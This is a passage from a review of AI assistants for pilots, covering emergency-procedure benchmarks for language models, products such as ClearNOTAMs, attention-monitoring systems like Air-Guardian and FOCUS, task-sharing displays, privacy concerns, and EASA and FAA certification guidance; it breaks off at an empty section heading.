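Newer models do better, but they still leave out steps and apply general rules to the wrong aircraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. The tasks came from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44. The tests assumed a human captain was flying while the model read instruments and operated switches. A model passed a task only if it reached every required final setting without breaking a safety rule.

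Each model tried every task three times. The table gives the share of attempts that passed, the share without a safety violation, and the share of tasks passed on all three attempts.

| Model | Passed | No safety violation | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
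| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

Two-thirds of the failed attempts achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other settings wrong. When a model omitted a step, it usually performed that step in at least one of its other two attempts. A pilot who has seen the assistant handle an emergency correctly once therefore cannot assume it will do so again.

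An electrical fire in the Cessna was especially difficult, and nine of the 12 models failed every attempt. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery armed, writing that this was its normal setting, and the battery kept the fire going. While the warning was still on, the model opened the cabin vents and switched the power back on, both of which the handbook forbids until the fire is out.

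During an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four models whose reasoning Yuan and colleagues examined closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. Their reason, to starve the fire, was plausible, but the instruction in the Piper's handbook is to open the flap. The false flap advice in the Beech was similarly based on a general rule instead of the instructions for that aircraft.

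The models had no handbook and relied on what they had learned in training. Access to the right page might correct the cowl flap error, but it would not necessarily stop a model from skipping steps. The captain also chose where to land, so the benchmark does not test diversion decisions or weather interpretation.

Multiple-choice tests are a poor substitute for such exercises. On a separate aviation knowledge quiz by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3.5 397B scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it passed less than half as many of the emergency tasks. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) asked 44 models 300 questions, mostly on airport ground operations and regulations. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 82.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 80.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79%. A small, informal quiz of aviation professionals gave a reference score of about 95%. Some of the gap may come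 from errors in the answer key, which Brooker and Hughes found when nearly all the models gave the same answer and it differed from the key.

*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 with and without an assistant that searches manuals from an iPad. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and had built a new version that can speak and process images.

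### Products in use and plans

In July 2026, the aviation software company Jeppesen ForeFlight launched ClearNOTAMs, a tool for pilots that summarises coded NOTAMs in plain language and keeps the original notices available (Ryan, 2026, *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*). Pilots can check a summary against the original, but anyone who reads only the summary would miss whatever it leaves out.

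The company's first three AI agents, programs that work through a task in several steps, are for airline operations outside the cockpit. It introduced them on its Airflow platform in October 2026. One helps crews trade trips, one helps planners build crew schedules, and one compares responses when aircraft or crews become unavailable. The agents explain their recommendations, and people decide whether to follow them. The company was seeking airlines for a development phase and planned a wider release for early 2027. Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, reports that the company plans hundreds more agents.

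Jeppesen ForeFlight and Archer Aviation, a developer of electric air taxis, are adding a cockpit tool to the ForeFlight Mobile app that transcribes controllers' instructions, according to *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile* (Daleo, 2026). It would work without an internet connection and help pilots check that they have repeated an instruction correctly. The companies had only begun the integration in November 2026 and expect to give more details in 2027.

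Airbus is further from a cockpit product. On 28 May 2026 it announced an agreement with the French company Mistral AI for licences to all of Mistral's products and access to its researchers. The uses listed in Airbus (2026) are automating technical documents, supporting engineers and military applications. Airbus says work has begun in some areas, but it mentions only "exploring" models on board aircraft. Its example of onboard use is automatic object recognition, a different task from answering a pilot's questions. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* indicates that Airbus also has help for pilots in mind.

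### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most common safeguard is to tie each answer to a passage in an approved document. The drone-regulation assistant by Immordino and colleagues must use only the passages it retrieves and cite them. The researchers divided the regulations by hand into passages that each match one article or piece of guidance. This makes an answer easier to check, but a citation does not prove that the answer follows from the passage. Claude 3 Opus had the Beech manual and still gave the wrong flap setting, so access to documents is not enough. Displaying the manual's own words would remove errors of wording, though the search could still find the wrong page.

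Showing pilots the model's reasoning is of limited help. Yuan and colleagues examined 1,580 missed goals and safety violations by four models. The models gave no reason for 63% of them, and some of the reasons they did give were convincing but wrong.

A second safeguard is to restrict the assistant to a few tasks. LISA's results support this, but they come from only two scenarios, and LISA also had the advantage of live data. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* recommends keeping current models out of direct control and using them for jobs such as drafting routine messages. Engineers can test a narrow task more thoroughly, and a person can often check the output against the original, as with ClearNOTAMs.

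An assistant can also refuse to answer when it lacks evidence. This lowers the error rate of its answers only if it is more likely to refuse the questions it would get wrong. Suppose 15 of 100 answers would be wrong. If the assistant refuses 20 questions at random, it avoids about 3 wrong answers, and about 15% of the remaining 80 are still wrong. If the 20 refusals include 9 of the wrong answers, the error rate falls to 7.5%. Either way, the pilot has to look up 20 answers without the assistant's help. The drone assistant is designed to be cautious when its documents do not support an answer, but the cockpit studies provide little evidence on refusals. Yuan and colleagues instructed their models to act without asking the captain for clarification.

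Schlichting and colleagues also rely on the pilot as the final authority. The two pilots who received the false flap advice had that authority, but were unlikely to catch the error because the model repeated a rule that is correct for the aircraft in which most pilots learn to fly.

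## Assistants that monitor the pilot or share out tasks

Some systems, unlike the language-model assistants, monitor the pilot as well as the aircraft. They estimate where the pilot is looking, whether the pilot is stressed or drowsy, or how much work is coming up. Depending on the design, they then highlight an instrument or take over a task or the controls.

### Air-Guardian

Air-Guardian, a research system from MIT, takes over the steering when the pilot and a neural network pay attention to different things. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, describe how it works:

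1. The network receives the same image as the pilot and calculates its own steering command. It learned to fly by imitating two hours of expert flights in a simulator.
2. An algorithm traces the command back through the network and gives each pixel a weight for its influence. These weights form a saliency map, which shows what the network relies on.
3. An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking.
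4. The system calculates the centre of the saliency map and its distance from the point of gaze.
5. If the distance is below a threshold, the pilot steers. If it is above the threshold, the network steers.

The formula printed in the paper has the last rule the wrong way round, but the text is clear. The centre is a weighted average of the pixel positions:

centre = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This works well if the map has one bright spot. But if the network gives equal weight to rocks at pixels 100 and 500, the centre is at pixel 300, where there may be nothing. A pilot who looks straight at the first rock is looking 200 pixels away from the centre, so with a threshold of 150 the network would take over, even though its map also highlights that rock. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose map highlights mainly the next waypoint. They say that other networks, with more scattered maps, would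 need additional criteria.

Six people with no training in the task tested the system in a simulated canyon, where they had to collect stars and avoid obstacles. Each flew ten rounds alone and ten with the guardian. The collision rate was 46% alone and 23% with the guardian, and the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Yin and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0004 for the difference in collisions. A simple comparison of the two rates, with 60 rounds in each condition, gives about 0.008. This is still significant, but the comparison treats rounds by the same person as independent.

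The testers were beginners because the network does not fly better than a professional pilot. This limits what the result means for airlines, since the same handovers could make the flying worse with a professional at the controls. If the network flies better than the tester, giving it control at random moments might also reduce collisions. The paper reports no comparison with random handovers, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from measuring attention.

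The team also tested the method on a real drone. Six people each flew it towards a red camping chair eight times alone and eight times with the guardian. The guardian reduced the average top speed by 29% and the largest deviation from the direct line by 17%, though the second result was only just significant. For these tests, the researchers first replaced the pilot's gaze with the saliency map of a second network trained to imitate one pilot, and then also flew with an eye tracker.

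Air-Guardian does more than advise the pilot. It takes control without the pilot's approval, so it is not human-in-the-loop, and unlike an autopilot, it does not need the pilot to engage it. The pilot may not notice the change. According to MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation*, feedback on the system included a suggestion to add an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian has control.

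The method can also combine the two commands instead of switching between them. It looks for the command u that differs least from both, which in a simplified form means minimising

a × (u − pilot)² + b × (u − network)²

Here a and b set how much weight the pilot and the network each get. With equal weights, if the pilot steers 20 degrees left around a rock and the network steers 20 degrees right, the combined command is 0 degrees, straight at the rock. The system therefore needs a separate rule that excludes unsafe paths. In the simulator tests, it avoided this problem by giving full control to either the pilot or the network at any one time.

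A separate safety rule would also help when the pilot and the network look at the same place but the pilot steers badly. Air-Guardian leaves the pilot in control in that case, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee safety unless it also checks the pilot's commands.

### FOCUS, an assistant for startled pilots

Startle is a physical reflex that a loud bang can trigger. Surprise is the reaction to something unexpected, such as an autopilot behaving oddly, and it can occur without startle. Either can make a pilot lose track of the flight or make the wrong control input.

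Pilots can learn to relax, breathe and take stock before acting, but this is hard to remember in an emergency. *Recovery from startle and surprise* describes a "startle paradox", in which such techniques are hardest to apply when they would help most. Some pilots in that research did not use the method they had learned because they felt an urge to act quickly.

*FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that prompts the pilot. The assistant is part of HAIKU, a European project on AI in aviation, and has two functions.

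The first is to calm the pilot. A green light in the cockpit and around the edges of the screens brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle, and the pilot breathes in time with it. A device on the wrist vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a calm heartbeat.

The second is to direct the pilot's attention. An eye tracker records which instruments the pilot looks at, and FOCUS keeps a score for each important value, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot is not looking at that value, depending on how important the value is and how fast it is changing. When the score drops below a first threshold, a coloured box appears around the instrument. If the score keeps falling, the box changes to a more urgent design. The box disappears when the pilot looks at the instrument.

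FOCUS is also supposed to detect the startle and start by itself, but the prototype could not do this, so a researcher took the detector's place in the trial. Pilots could switch each function on or off from a tablet, which showed their heart rate and an overall score for their situation awareness.

Five professional pilots each flew alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. For all five, a lightning strike on the final approach disconnected the automation. Three also had cargo come loose after take-off, which pitched the nose up. On a scale from 1 to 10, the pilots rated the lightning strike 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise, and the cargo shift 3.7 for startle and 5 for surprise.

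The pilots found the boxes useful, especially after the autopilot failed, and rated this support 3.85 out of 5. One did not notice a change in speed until the box appeared. Another said he would have checked the right instruments anyway, but that the boxes saved him time.

The calming function had less effect. Some pilots struggled to concentrate on their breathing while dealing with the failures, and one noticed the light only during its last cycle. Nobody noticed the vibration during the emergencies. One pilot saw this as an advantage because the vibration added no workload, but the trial could not show whether it slowed anyone's heart. Nobody found the heart rate display useful, because they had no attention to spare for it.

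The trial was too small for statistical analysis, and the pilots did not fly the same emergencies without FOCUS. It shows that pilots accept the idea of attention boxes, but not that the boxes help them recover faster. The pilots were unsure whether the assistant would limit the effects of startle.

### When the machine misreads the pilot

The eye tracker in the FOCUS trial repeatedly failed to detect that pilots were looking at the heading or at their deviation from the approach path, so the red boxes around these instruments stayed on. Other boxes appeared because pilots had not looked at the instruments, and some pilots no longer knew which instrument to check first. FOCUS can therefore show the most boxes when the pilot is least able to take them in. Showing only one box at a time, for the most urgent value, might help.

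The opposite error is harder to notice. FOCUS removes the box after a glance, even if the pilot has not taken in the number. It supports perception, which is only the first part of situation awareness, and cannot detect whether the pilot has understood that the speed is too low. A pilot who gets used to the boxes may also stop scanning the instruments and wait for a box to appear, as some pilots did with the altitude alerter's tone.

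Normal gaze also depends on the pilot's role. In a crew of two, one pilot flies and the other monitors. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers could tell the two apart from their eye movements alone. An assistant designed around the flying pilot's gaze could misclassify good monitoring as inattention. For the same reason, Air-Guardian could take control of the aircraft from a pilot who looks down to check the fuel.

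Eye trackers also need to be tested in flight. *Eye Gaze Controlled Interfaces for Head Mounted and Multi-Functional Displays* (2020) notes that earlier work on controlling displays by gaze had used only simulators. It therefore examines how the trackers fail during manoeuvres in a Hawk jet trainer, where the pilot's body is under much higher forces than in a simulator.

Detecting a startle is a separate problem. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), which involved two of the FOCUS researchers, used machine learning to tell startle from surprise using body signals. The best method made a prediction from each type of signal, combined the predictions and was right 85.7% of the time on average.

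In service, a detector would also have to distinguish startles from many hours of normal flying. In an invented example, a pilot is startled once in 1,000 flight hours, and the detector catches 90% of startles but raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, it would detect 9 startles and raise 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A green light that pulses for no reason may do little harm during a quiet cruise but could distract the pilot on approach. An assistant that takes over tasks or the controls after a false alarm could do much more harm, so it needs stronger evidence before it acts.

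### The DLR display for sharing tasks

DARWIN, another European project, is developing assistants for flights with one pilot at the controls. CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*, which covers the project up to the end of 2024, describes two monitors. One detects when the pilot is drowsy, asleep or obviously incapacitated. The other estimates the pilot's current workload and predicts it along the planned route, so that the machine can take over tasks before a busy period.

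For this project, DLR built a "teaming display", which lists the tasks that are due and whether the pilot or the machine should do each one. It can assign tasks according to how well the pilot is performing, and the pilot can change the assignment by hand. From 16 June to 11 July 2025, DLR (2025) tested two versions of it with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator:

| | Lower automation | Higher automation |
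|---|---|---|
| When the machine proposes to reassign a task | The pilot has to agree | The change takes effect without confirmation |
| When the pilot has to make a decision | The display shows several options | The display shows one solution to accept or reject |

The lower version is human-in-the-loop throughout. The higher version is human-in-the-loop only for decisions, because it can reassign a task without asking.

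Each pilot flew four situations with the display and without it. The researchers recorded eye movements, decisions about tasks, workload and situation awareness. Four days after the last session, DLR published its first result, which was that the display can support a pilot who flies alone for some or all of a flight. DLR gave no figures for any of the measures, so the finding is preliminary.

The two versions also differ in two ways, so if pilots made worse decisions with the higher version, the cause could be either the single suggestion or the reassignment of tasks without their approval. The diversion and helicopter experiments give a reason to suspect the single suggestion, but separating the two effects would require testing a version that reassigns tasks automatically and still offers several options.

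DARWIN's assistant has also flown. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports four flights in May 2025 with four test pilots in a Pipistrel Panthera, a four-seat light aircraft. The pilots acted out several emergencies. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the system gave alerts at several levels and moved tasks to the machine. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started an automatic emergency landing. In a simulated passenger illness, it took over tasks such as suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control.

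These flights show that the functions work together in a real aircraft. They give little evidence of how reliably the system recognises a drowsy pilot, because someone acting drowsy may be easier to detect than someone slowly getting tired. They also cannot show how often the system would start an emergency landing with a healthy pilot on board.

### The JARVIS trials

JARVIS is a European project with three digital assistants, for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport operators. The one for pilots is the Airborne Digital Assistant (AIR-DA), from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. DLR (2025) tested it in the same simulator with 21 commercial pilots, from 29 September to 30 October 2025. Its job changes during the flight:

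- During taxi and take-off, it follows the pilot's radio conversation with air traffic control and helps with instructions and clearances.
- In the cruise, it supports situation awareness and decisions.
- Towards the end of the flight, it helps the pilot prepare for arrival and landing.

Each pilot flew three situations both with and without AIR-DA. The researchers recorded where pilots looked and what they decided about the rest of the flight, along with workload, situation awareness and trust. In November 2025, DLR was still evaluating the data and had not reported any measured effects. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the same trial and gives none either. CORDIS also lists a validation report among the project's results.

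Comparing each pilot with and without the assistant removes the effect of skill differences between pilots, which matters in a group as small as 21. But improvement from practice could look like a benefit of the assistant, as in the avionics experiment, unless half the pilots started with the assistant and half without.

### Who has the task now?

When tasks move between pilot and machine during a flight, a missed handover can leave a task undone or done twice. Suppose the machine takes over the radio while the pilot is busy, then hands it back. Both may answer the controller if the pilot doesn't notice the machine taking over, and nobody answers if the pilot doesn't notice it handing the radio back.

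Requiring the pilot's approval to reassign a task keeps the pilot informed, but it takes attention, and requests will usually come when the pilot is already busy. Automatic reassignment avoids this but makes it easier for the pilot to lose track of who is doing what. The two versions of DLR's display each use one of these approaches, so the detailed results should help designers choose. One compromise would be to let the machine take a task without approval but have the pilot confirm its return, when the pilot should have more time.

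The rule for handing a task back also needs care, because a machine that takes and returns a task at the same workload level can keep switching. Suppose the machine takes over the radio when the pilot's workload is above 70 on a scale of 100, and returns it when the workload is below 70. The radio accounts for 15 points. At a workload of 75, the machine takes the radio, which lowers the workload to 60. It then returns the radio, the workload goes back up to 75, and the cycle repeats. If the machine instead waits until the workload is below 50, returning the radio raises the workload to less than 65, so the pilot keeps the radio.

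Workload predictions can also get the timing wrong. If a busy period is predicted for 10:00 but begins at 9:55, the handover happens during it. The DARWIN report lists the timing of tasks as something to improve, and says the project needs to learn more about how much multitasking and switching between unrelated tasks add to workload. A handover is such a switch, so a monitor that leaves out this extra load will overestimate how much the handover helps.

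At a JARVIS workshop for people who design such assistants, some questioned whether an assistant should share tasks like a colleague or remain a tool. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) compares the issues raised there with guidance from the US National Academies and concludes that current automation is not yet good enough for effective teaming.

### Privacy

Data on a pilot's eyes and heart is more personal than data on the aircraft. Pilots could lose the medical certificate they need to work if the data showed an irregular heartbeat, and a record of drowsiness could lead to questions about how they spent the night before. FOCUS calculates how recently the pilot looked at each important instrument. If an airline stored this data, a manager or a court could find out, for example, that a captain had not checked the speed for 40 seconds.

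Designers can reduce the problem by storing less data. An assistant needs to know only where the pilot has recently looked to decide whether to highlight an instrument, so it could process gaze data on board and delete it soon after. A monitor that checks only for obvious incapacitation can ignore small changes in heart rate. But engineers need recordings to find false alarms, and accident investigators would want them too. Removing names offers limited protection because an airline knows who flew each flight.

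Airlines already record aircraft data, and agreements with pilots can limit when airlines use it to discipline them. Similar agreements could cover gaze and heart data. They would have to allow for errors, because in the invented example of the startle detector, 92% of the entries in a pilot's record would be false alarms.

One pilot in the FOCUS trial suggested using the smartwatches that pilots already own. This would save the airline from buying separate devices, but a private watch may also record the pilot's sleep and heart rate at home. An airline-owned device that works only in the cockpit would keep work data separate from this private data.

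## What regulators require of AI that advises pilots

A manufacturer must convince a regulator that a new system is safe enough before installing it in an airliner. For software, much of the evidence is records linking each part of the program to a requirement. This works poorly for a program that has learned its task from examples, so EASA and the FAA are developing additional methods. EASA has published the more detailed plans, but they are still guidance and proposals.

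### Why traceable requirements are not enough

Safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure, according to Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper (2024), so regulators don't normally ask how likely software is to fail. For software, they rely on development assurance, a strict process for finding and removing mistakes. Engineers break each requirement down into smaller ones, write code to meet them, and test it against them.

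If a diversion program has to mark every airport where the tailwind exceeds 10 knots, a programmer writes a line that compares the tailwind with 10. An inspector can trace this line to the requirement and test it with 9, 10 and 11 knots. The inspector can also look for lines that no requirement calls for, which might do something nobody wanted.

For a neural network that finds runways in camera images, the requirement may be clear, such as finding the runway from 3 nautical miles away. But training sets perhaps a million numbers inside the network, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. Checking that the tests have run every line of code also helps little, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. If the training data included too few wet runways, the network may fail on them even though no line of code is wrong.

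EASA keeps traceable requirements for the whole system and adds "learning assurance" for the learned part. The developer has to show that the data is correct and represents the conditions of use, that the training worked, and that the model performs well on new data and under disturbances.

Because experience with these methods is limited, EASA will at first restrict how critical a learned component can be. In aviation, a component's level depends on the worst effect of its failure, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at levels C and D, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D.

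The grade of a diversion assistant therefore depends partly on whether the crew would notice a bad suggestion. The Hanover scenario is a reason to doubt any claim by a manufacturer that the effect would be minor because the pilots would catch it.

### EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI systems into levels by what the machine does and how much authority the human keeps. It defines authority as the ability of the human or the machine to make decisions without the other's approval. The levels build on the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues.

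| Level | What the machine does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the human to decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, and may decide, while the human can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions fairly independently, while the human can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, and the human overrides it when an alert makes this necessary | Limited |
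| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None |

A program that predicts the weather at an airport would be Level 1A, because EASA includes prediction in that level. If the program also suggested a route around a storm, it would be Level 1B.

EASA gives a diversion assistant as an example of Level 1B. The assistant can stay at that level even if it shows only some of the possible airports, or makes a single suggestion that the pilot can accept or change.

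An assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for the approach is Level 2A, even if the pilot decides when it starts. A virtual co-pilot is Level 2B. It shares tasks and goals with the pilot, communicates in ordinary language, and can adjust the plan and the division of tasks during the flight.

A system's highest capability sets its level, and the level does not change in flight. A Level 2B virtual co-pilot is therefore still Level 2B when it is only reading out the weather. If it is unclear which of two levels applies, the applicant should assume the higher one.

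This rule matters for displays that influence a decision without naming an option. The continuous-support version of the diversion assistant only marked problems, which suggests Level 1A, but its red highlight on Berlin's runway made Hanover look better to some pilots, which could justify Level 1B. The level matters because EASA expects AI-specific explanations for the pilot only from Level 1B upwards.

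Issue 02 assigns levels only to systems that contain machine learning. The assistant that recommended Hanover had hand-set weights, so it would fall outside the scheme. If its ranking had been learned, the pilots could have made the same mistake, but the manufacturer would have had to meet the additional objectives.

### The boundary between 1B and 2A

At Level 1B the pilot chooses an option and carries it out, while at Level 2A the machine can carry it out and sometimes choose it too. A diversion assistant that only lists airports is Level 1B. It would be Level 2A if it also reprogrammed the route and turned the aircraft after the pilot selected an airport.

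Issue 02 is not entirely consistent about whether a Level 1 system can act automatically. EASA says in one place that the human carries out all actions at Level 1, but it allows some automatic action in a note. One of its Level 1B examples is a suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes, and equipment could easily tune the accepted frequency by itself. The approach assistant may belong in Level 2A because it carries out a whole series of actions, but EASA does not say how many actions put a system in that level.

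Level 2A also covers two arrangements that are very different for the pilot. The approach assistant is human-in-the-loop because it can wait for the pilot's decision. In another of EASA's examples, a system decides whether to continue with an automatic landing when the aircraft reaches the height at which the crew must either continue or abandon the approach. The pilot can overrule the system, but if the pilot does nothing, the aircraft lands. EASA considers the pilot to have full authority in both cases, although in the second the pilot has only moments to use it.

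EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The agency wants the human to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the machine and recover. The experiments with flight planning and diversion aids support this warning.

Up to Level 2, the human stays accountable for the operation. At Level 3A, a person might supervise a fleet of drones and step in only when there is an alert about one of them. EASA says it will have to consider how giving the machine this much authority affects accountability.

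### The objectives on confidence and monitoring

Issue 02 contains numbered objectives for applicants. Three of them deal directly with uncertainty:

- **EXP-04:** the system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty.
- **EXP-05:** the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), in both their range and their distribution.
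- **EXP-07:** the system should be able to monitor whether the confidence in its output is within the level specified for operation.

Suppose a runway detector has an ODD that requires visibility of at least 5 km, and its specified minimum confidence is 90%. Four invented approaches show what the two monitors can catch:

| Approach | Detector's confidence | Input monitor (EXP-05) | Confidence monitor (EXP-07) |
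|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, runway found | 96% | No alert | No alert |
| Fog, visibility 2 km, wrong position | 98% | Alert | No alert |
| Clear weather, worn markings, wrong position | 70% | No alert | Alert |
| Clear weather, road mistaken for runway | 95% | No alert | No alert |

The input monitor catches the high-confidence mistake in fog, but neither monitor catches one inside the operational design domain (ODD), so the error rate there has to be low.

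EASA does not specify how good the estimates and monitors must be. EXP-04 does not mention calibration, so an overconfident detector could still meet it. EASA does call calibration important for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations. EXP-05 sets no limit on false alarms, although the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested raised many. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be ready for some of the objectives.

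An input monitor would probably not have exposed the problem at Hanover. The weather, runway and fuel figures were all normal, and the assistant had no traffic data to check. To catch the error, the designers would have had to include the number of other diverting flights in the ODD and give the assistant a way to obtain that number.

### What the pilot has to see

A system that can state its confidence might not show it to the pilot. A designer could use the confidence only inside the software, for example to hide every suggestion with confidence below 90%. EASA put the three objectives in a part of the guidance that mainly serves engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. It wants the confidence figure included in explanations "as needed", which leaves room for judgement.

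A separate part, on operational explainability, covers what people need while using the system. For each relevant output, the applicant first works out what explanation the user needs (EXP-10). The explanation should be clear (EXP-11) and help the user judge whether the suggestion is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA lists what it might contain:

- the goal behind the suggestion
- the steps and the weight of each factor
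- the circumstances the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data

EASA also says that two pilots should base their assessment of the weather on the same source, because different sources can have different values and different levels of confidence.

Pilots in the diversion experiment asked most about the circumstances the assistant took into account. EASA's list does not cover what a system leaves out, such as the traffic at Hanover.

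Two EASA objectives deal with the results of the monitoring. Under EXP-18, the pilot's training and instructions should include procedures for what to do when the monitors detect a problem with the inputs or the confidence. Under EXP-19, the pilot should be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA does not require a continuous display of confidence.

This distinction could affect safety, because the display that reduced stalls in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment showed the system's confidence continuously. A manufacturer could probably meet EASA's objectives without such a display if it justified the omission when it worked out what the pilot needs. EASA could make that harder by requiring evidence from tests with pilots whenever a designer wants to leave out confidence information.

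EASA leaves the detail and timing of explanations to the designer, who has to consider the user's expertise and how urgent the situation is. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. Users should also be able to ask for more detail (EXP-16). But EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time when time is critical. Pilots then have to rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls latent explainability. The designers of ACAS X, which is not a learned system, made a similar choice when they left the probabilities out of its advisories.

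EASA sees no need for dedicated guidance on explanations for the Level 1A weather predictor because it considers the existing cockpit design rules sufficient. The main one, CS 25.1302, aims to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that still occur. The predictor would have to be able to estimate its confidence, but designers would have no AI-specific guidance on how to show it. This is a weakness because weather forecasts are among the outputs whose uncertainty pilots most need to understand, and Knecht's experiment showed that pilots can misread it.

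### What is binding and what is still a proposal

EASA's AI-specific objectives are not generally binding. The concept paper that sets them out is guidance, though EASA can refer to it in a particular certification project through a Certification Review Item. The ordinary certification rules apply whether or not a system uses AI.

EASA took the first formal step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act and says it should later allow AI to be used in more areas of aviation.

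The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, according to EASA's announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and knowledge-based and generative AI in a later extension. The current proposal therefore does not cover cockpit assistants built on language models.

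Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal also keeps the initial limit on how critical an AI system can be and does not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change process. A diversion assistant could not, for instance, adjust its weights after each flight to match the airports that crews had chosen. This prevents untested changes, but it also leaves known faults in place until the developer releases an update.

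The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is a general framework. A second will connect it to the existing rules for each area of aviation, which include those for aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes, according to the EASA terms of reference. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. It was not listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* at the end of May. EASA's September paper for the Asia-Pacific conference mentions only the first and still describes it as a proposal, so both parts of the framework were awaiting adoption.

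On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, where the human may supervise from a distance or be absent. EASA's September paper also includes a Level 0, for systems that automatically gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision. A weather forecast that pilots use would still be Level 1.

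Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules or knowledge, so including it could bring some hand-written decision aids into the scheme. In Issue 02, EASA said it did not want to cover rule-based algorithms it had already certified, and planned to define a boundary for each technique. That boundary will determine whether a diversion assistant with hand-set weights needs an AI level.

The law behind the proposals is also changing. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) adopted a resolution on a bill to simplify the AI Act's rules and amend the EU's basic aviation regulation.

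### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles and planned work, but nothing comparable to EASA's numbered objectives. The FAA wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first and work within the existing certification system as far as possible. It also wants to rely on standards that industry and regulators develop together.

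The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can test a learned system before delivery, but a learning system may behave differently a month later, so the FAA wants separate ways of assuring its safety. EASA's proposal addresses this problem by not permitting learning in service for now.

The FAA and EASA describe the machine's role differently. The FAA wants to avoid personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" at Level 2, although it refers to a machine's "situation representation" rather than its "situation awareness". This wording could influence design, because a pilot may expect a "teammate" to notice problems it was not built to detect.

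Both agencies expect to use a standard from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. The committee's draft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, describes a process for developing and approving aviation products that use machine learning. A common standard could spare manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence. The standard was still under development when EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024, and EASA planned to complete its own means of compliance as the standard progressed.

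### Objections from pilots

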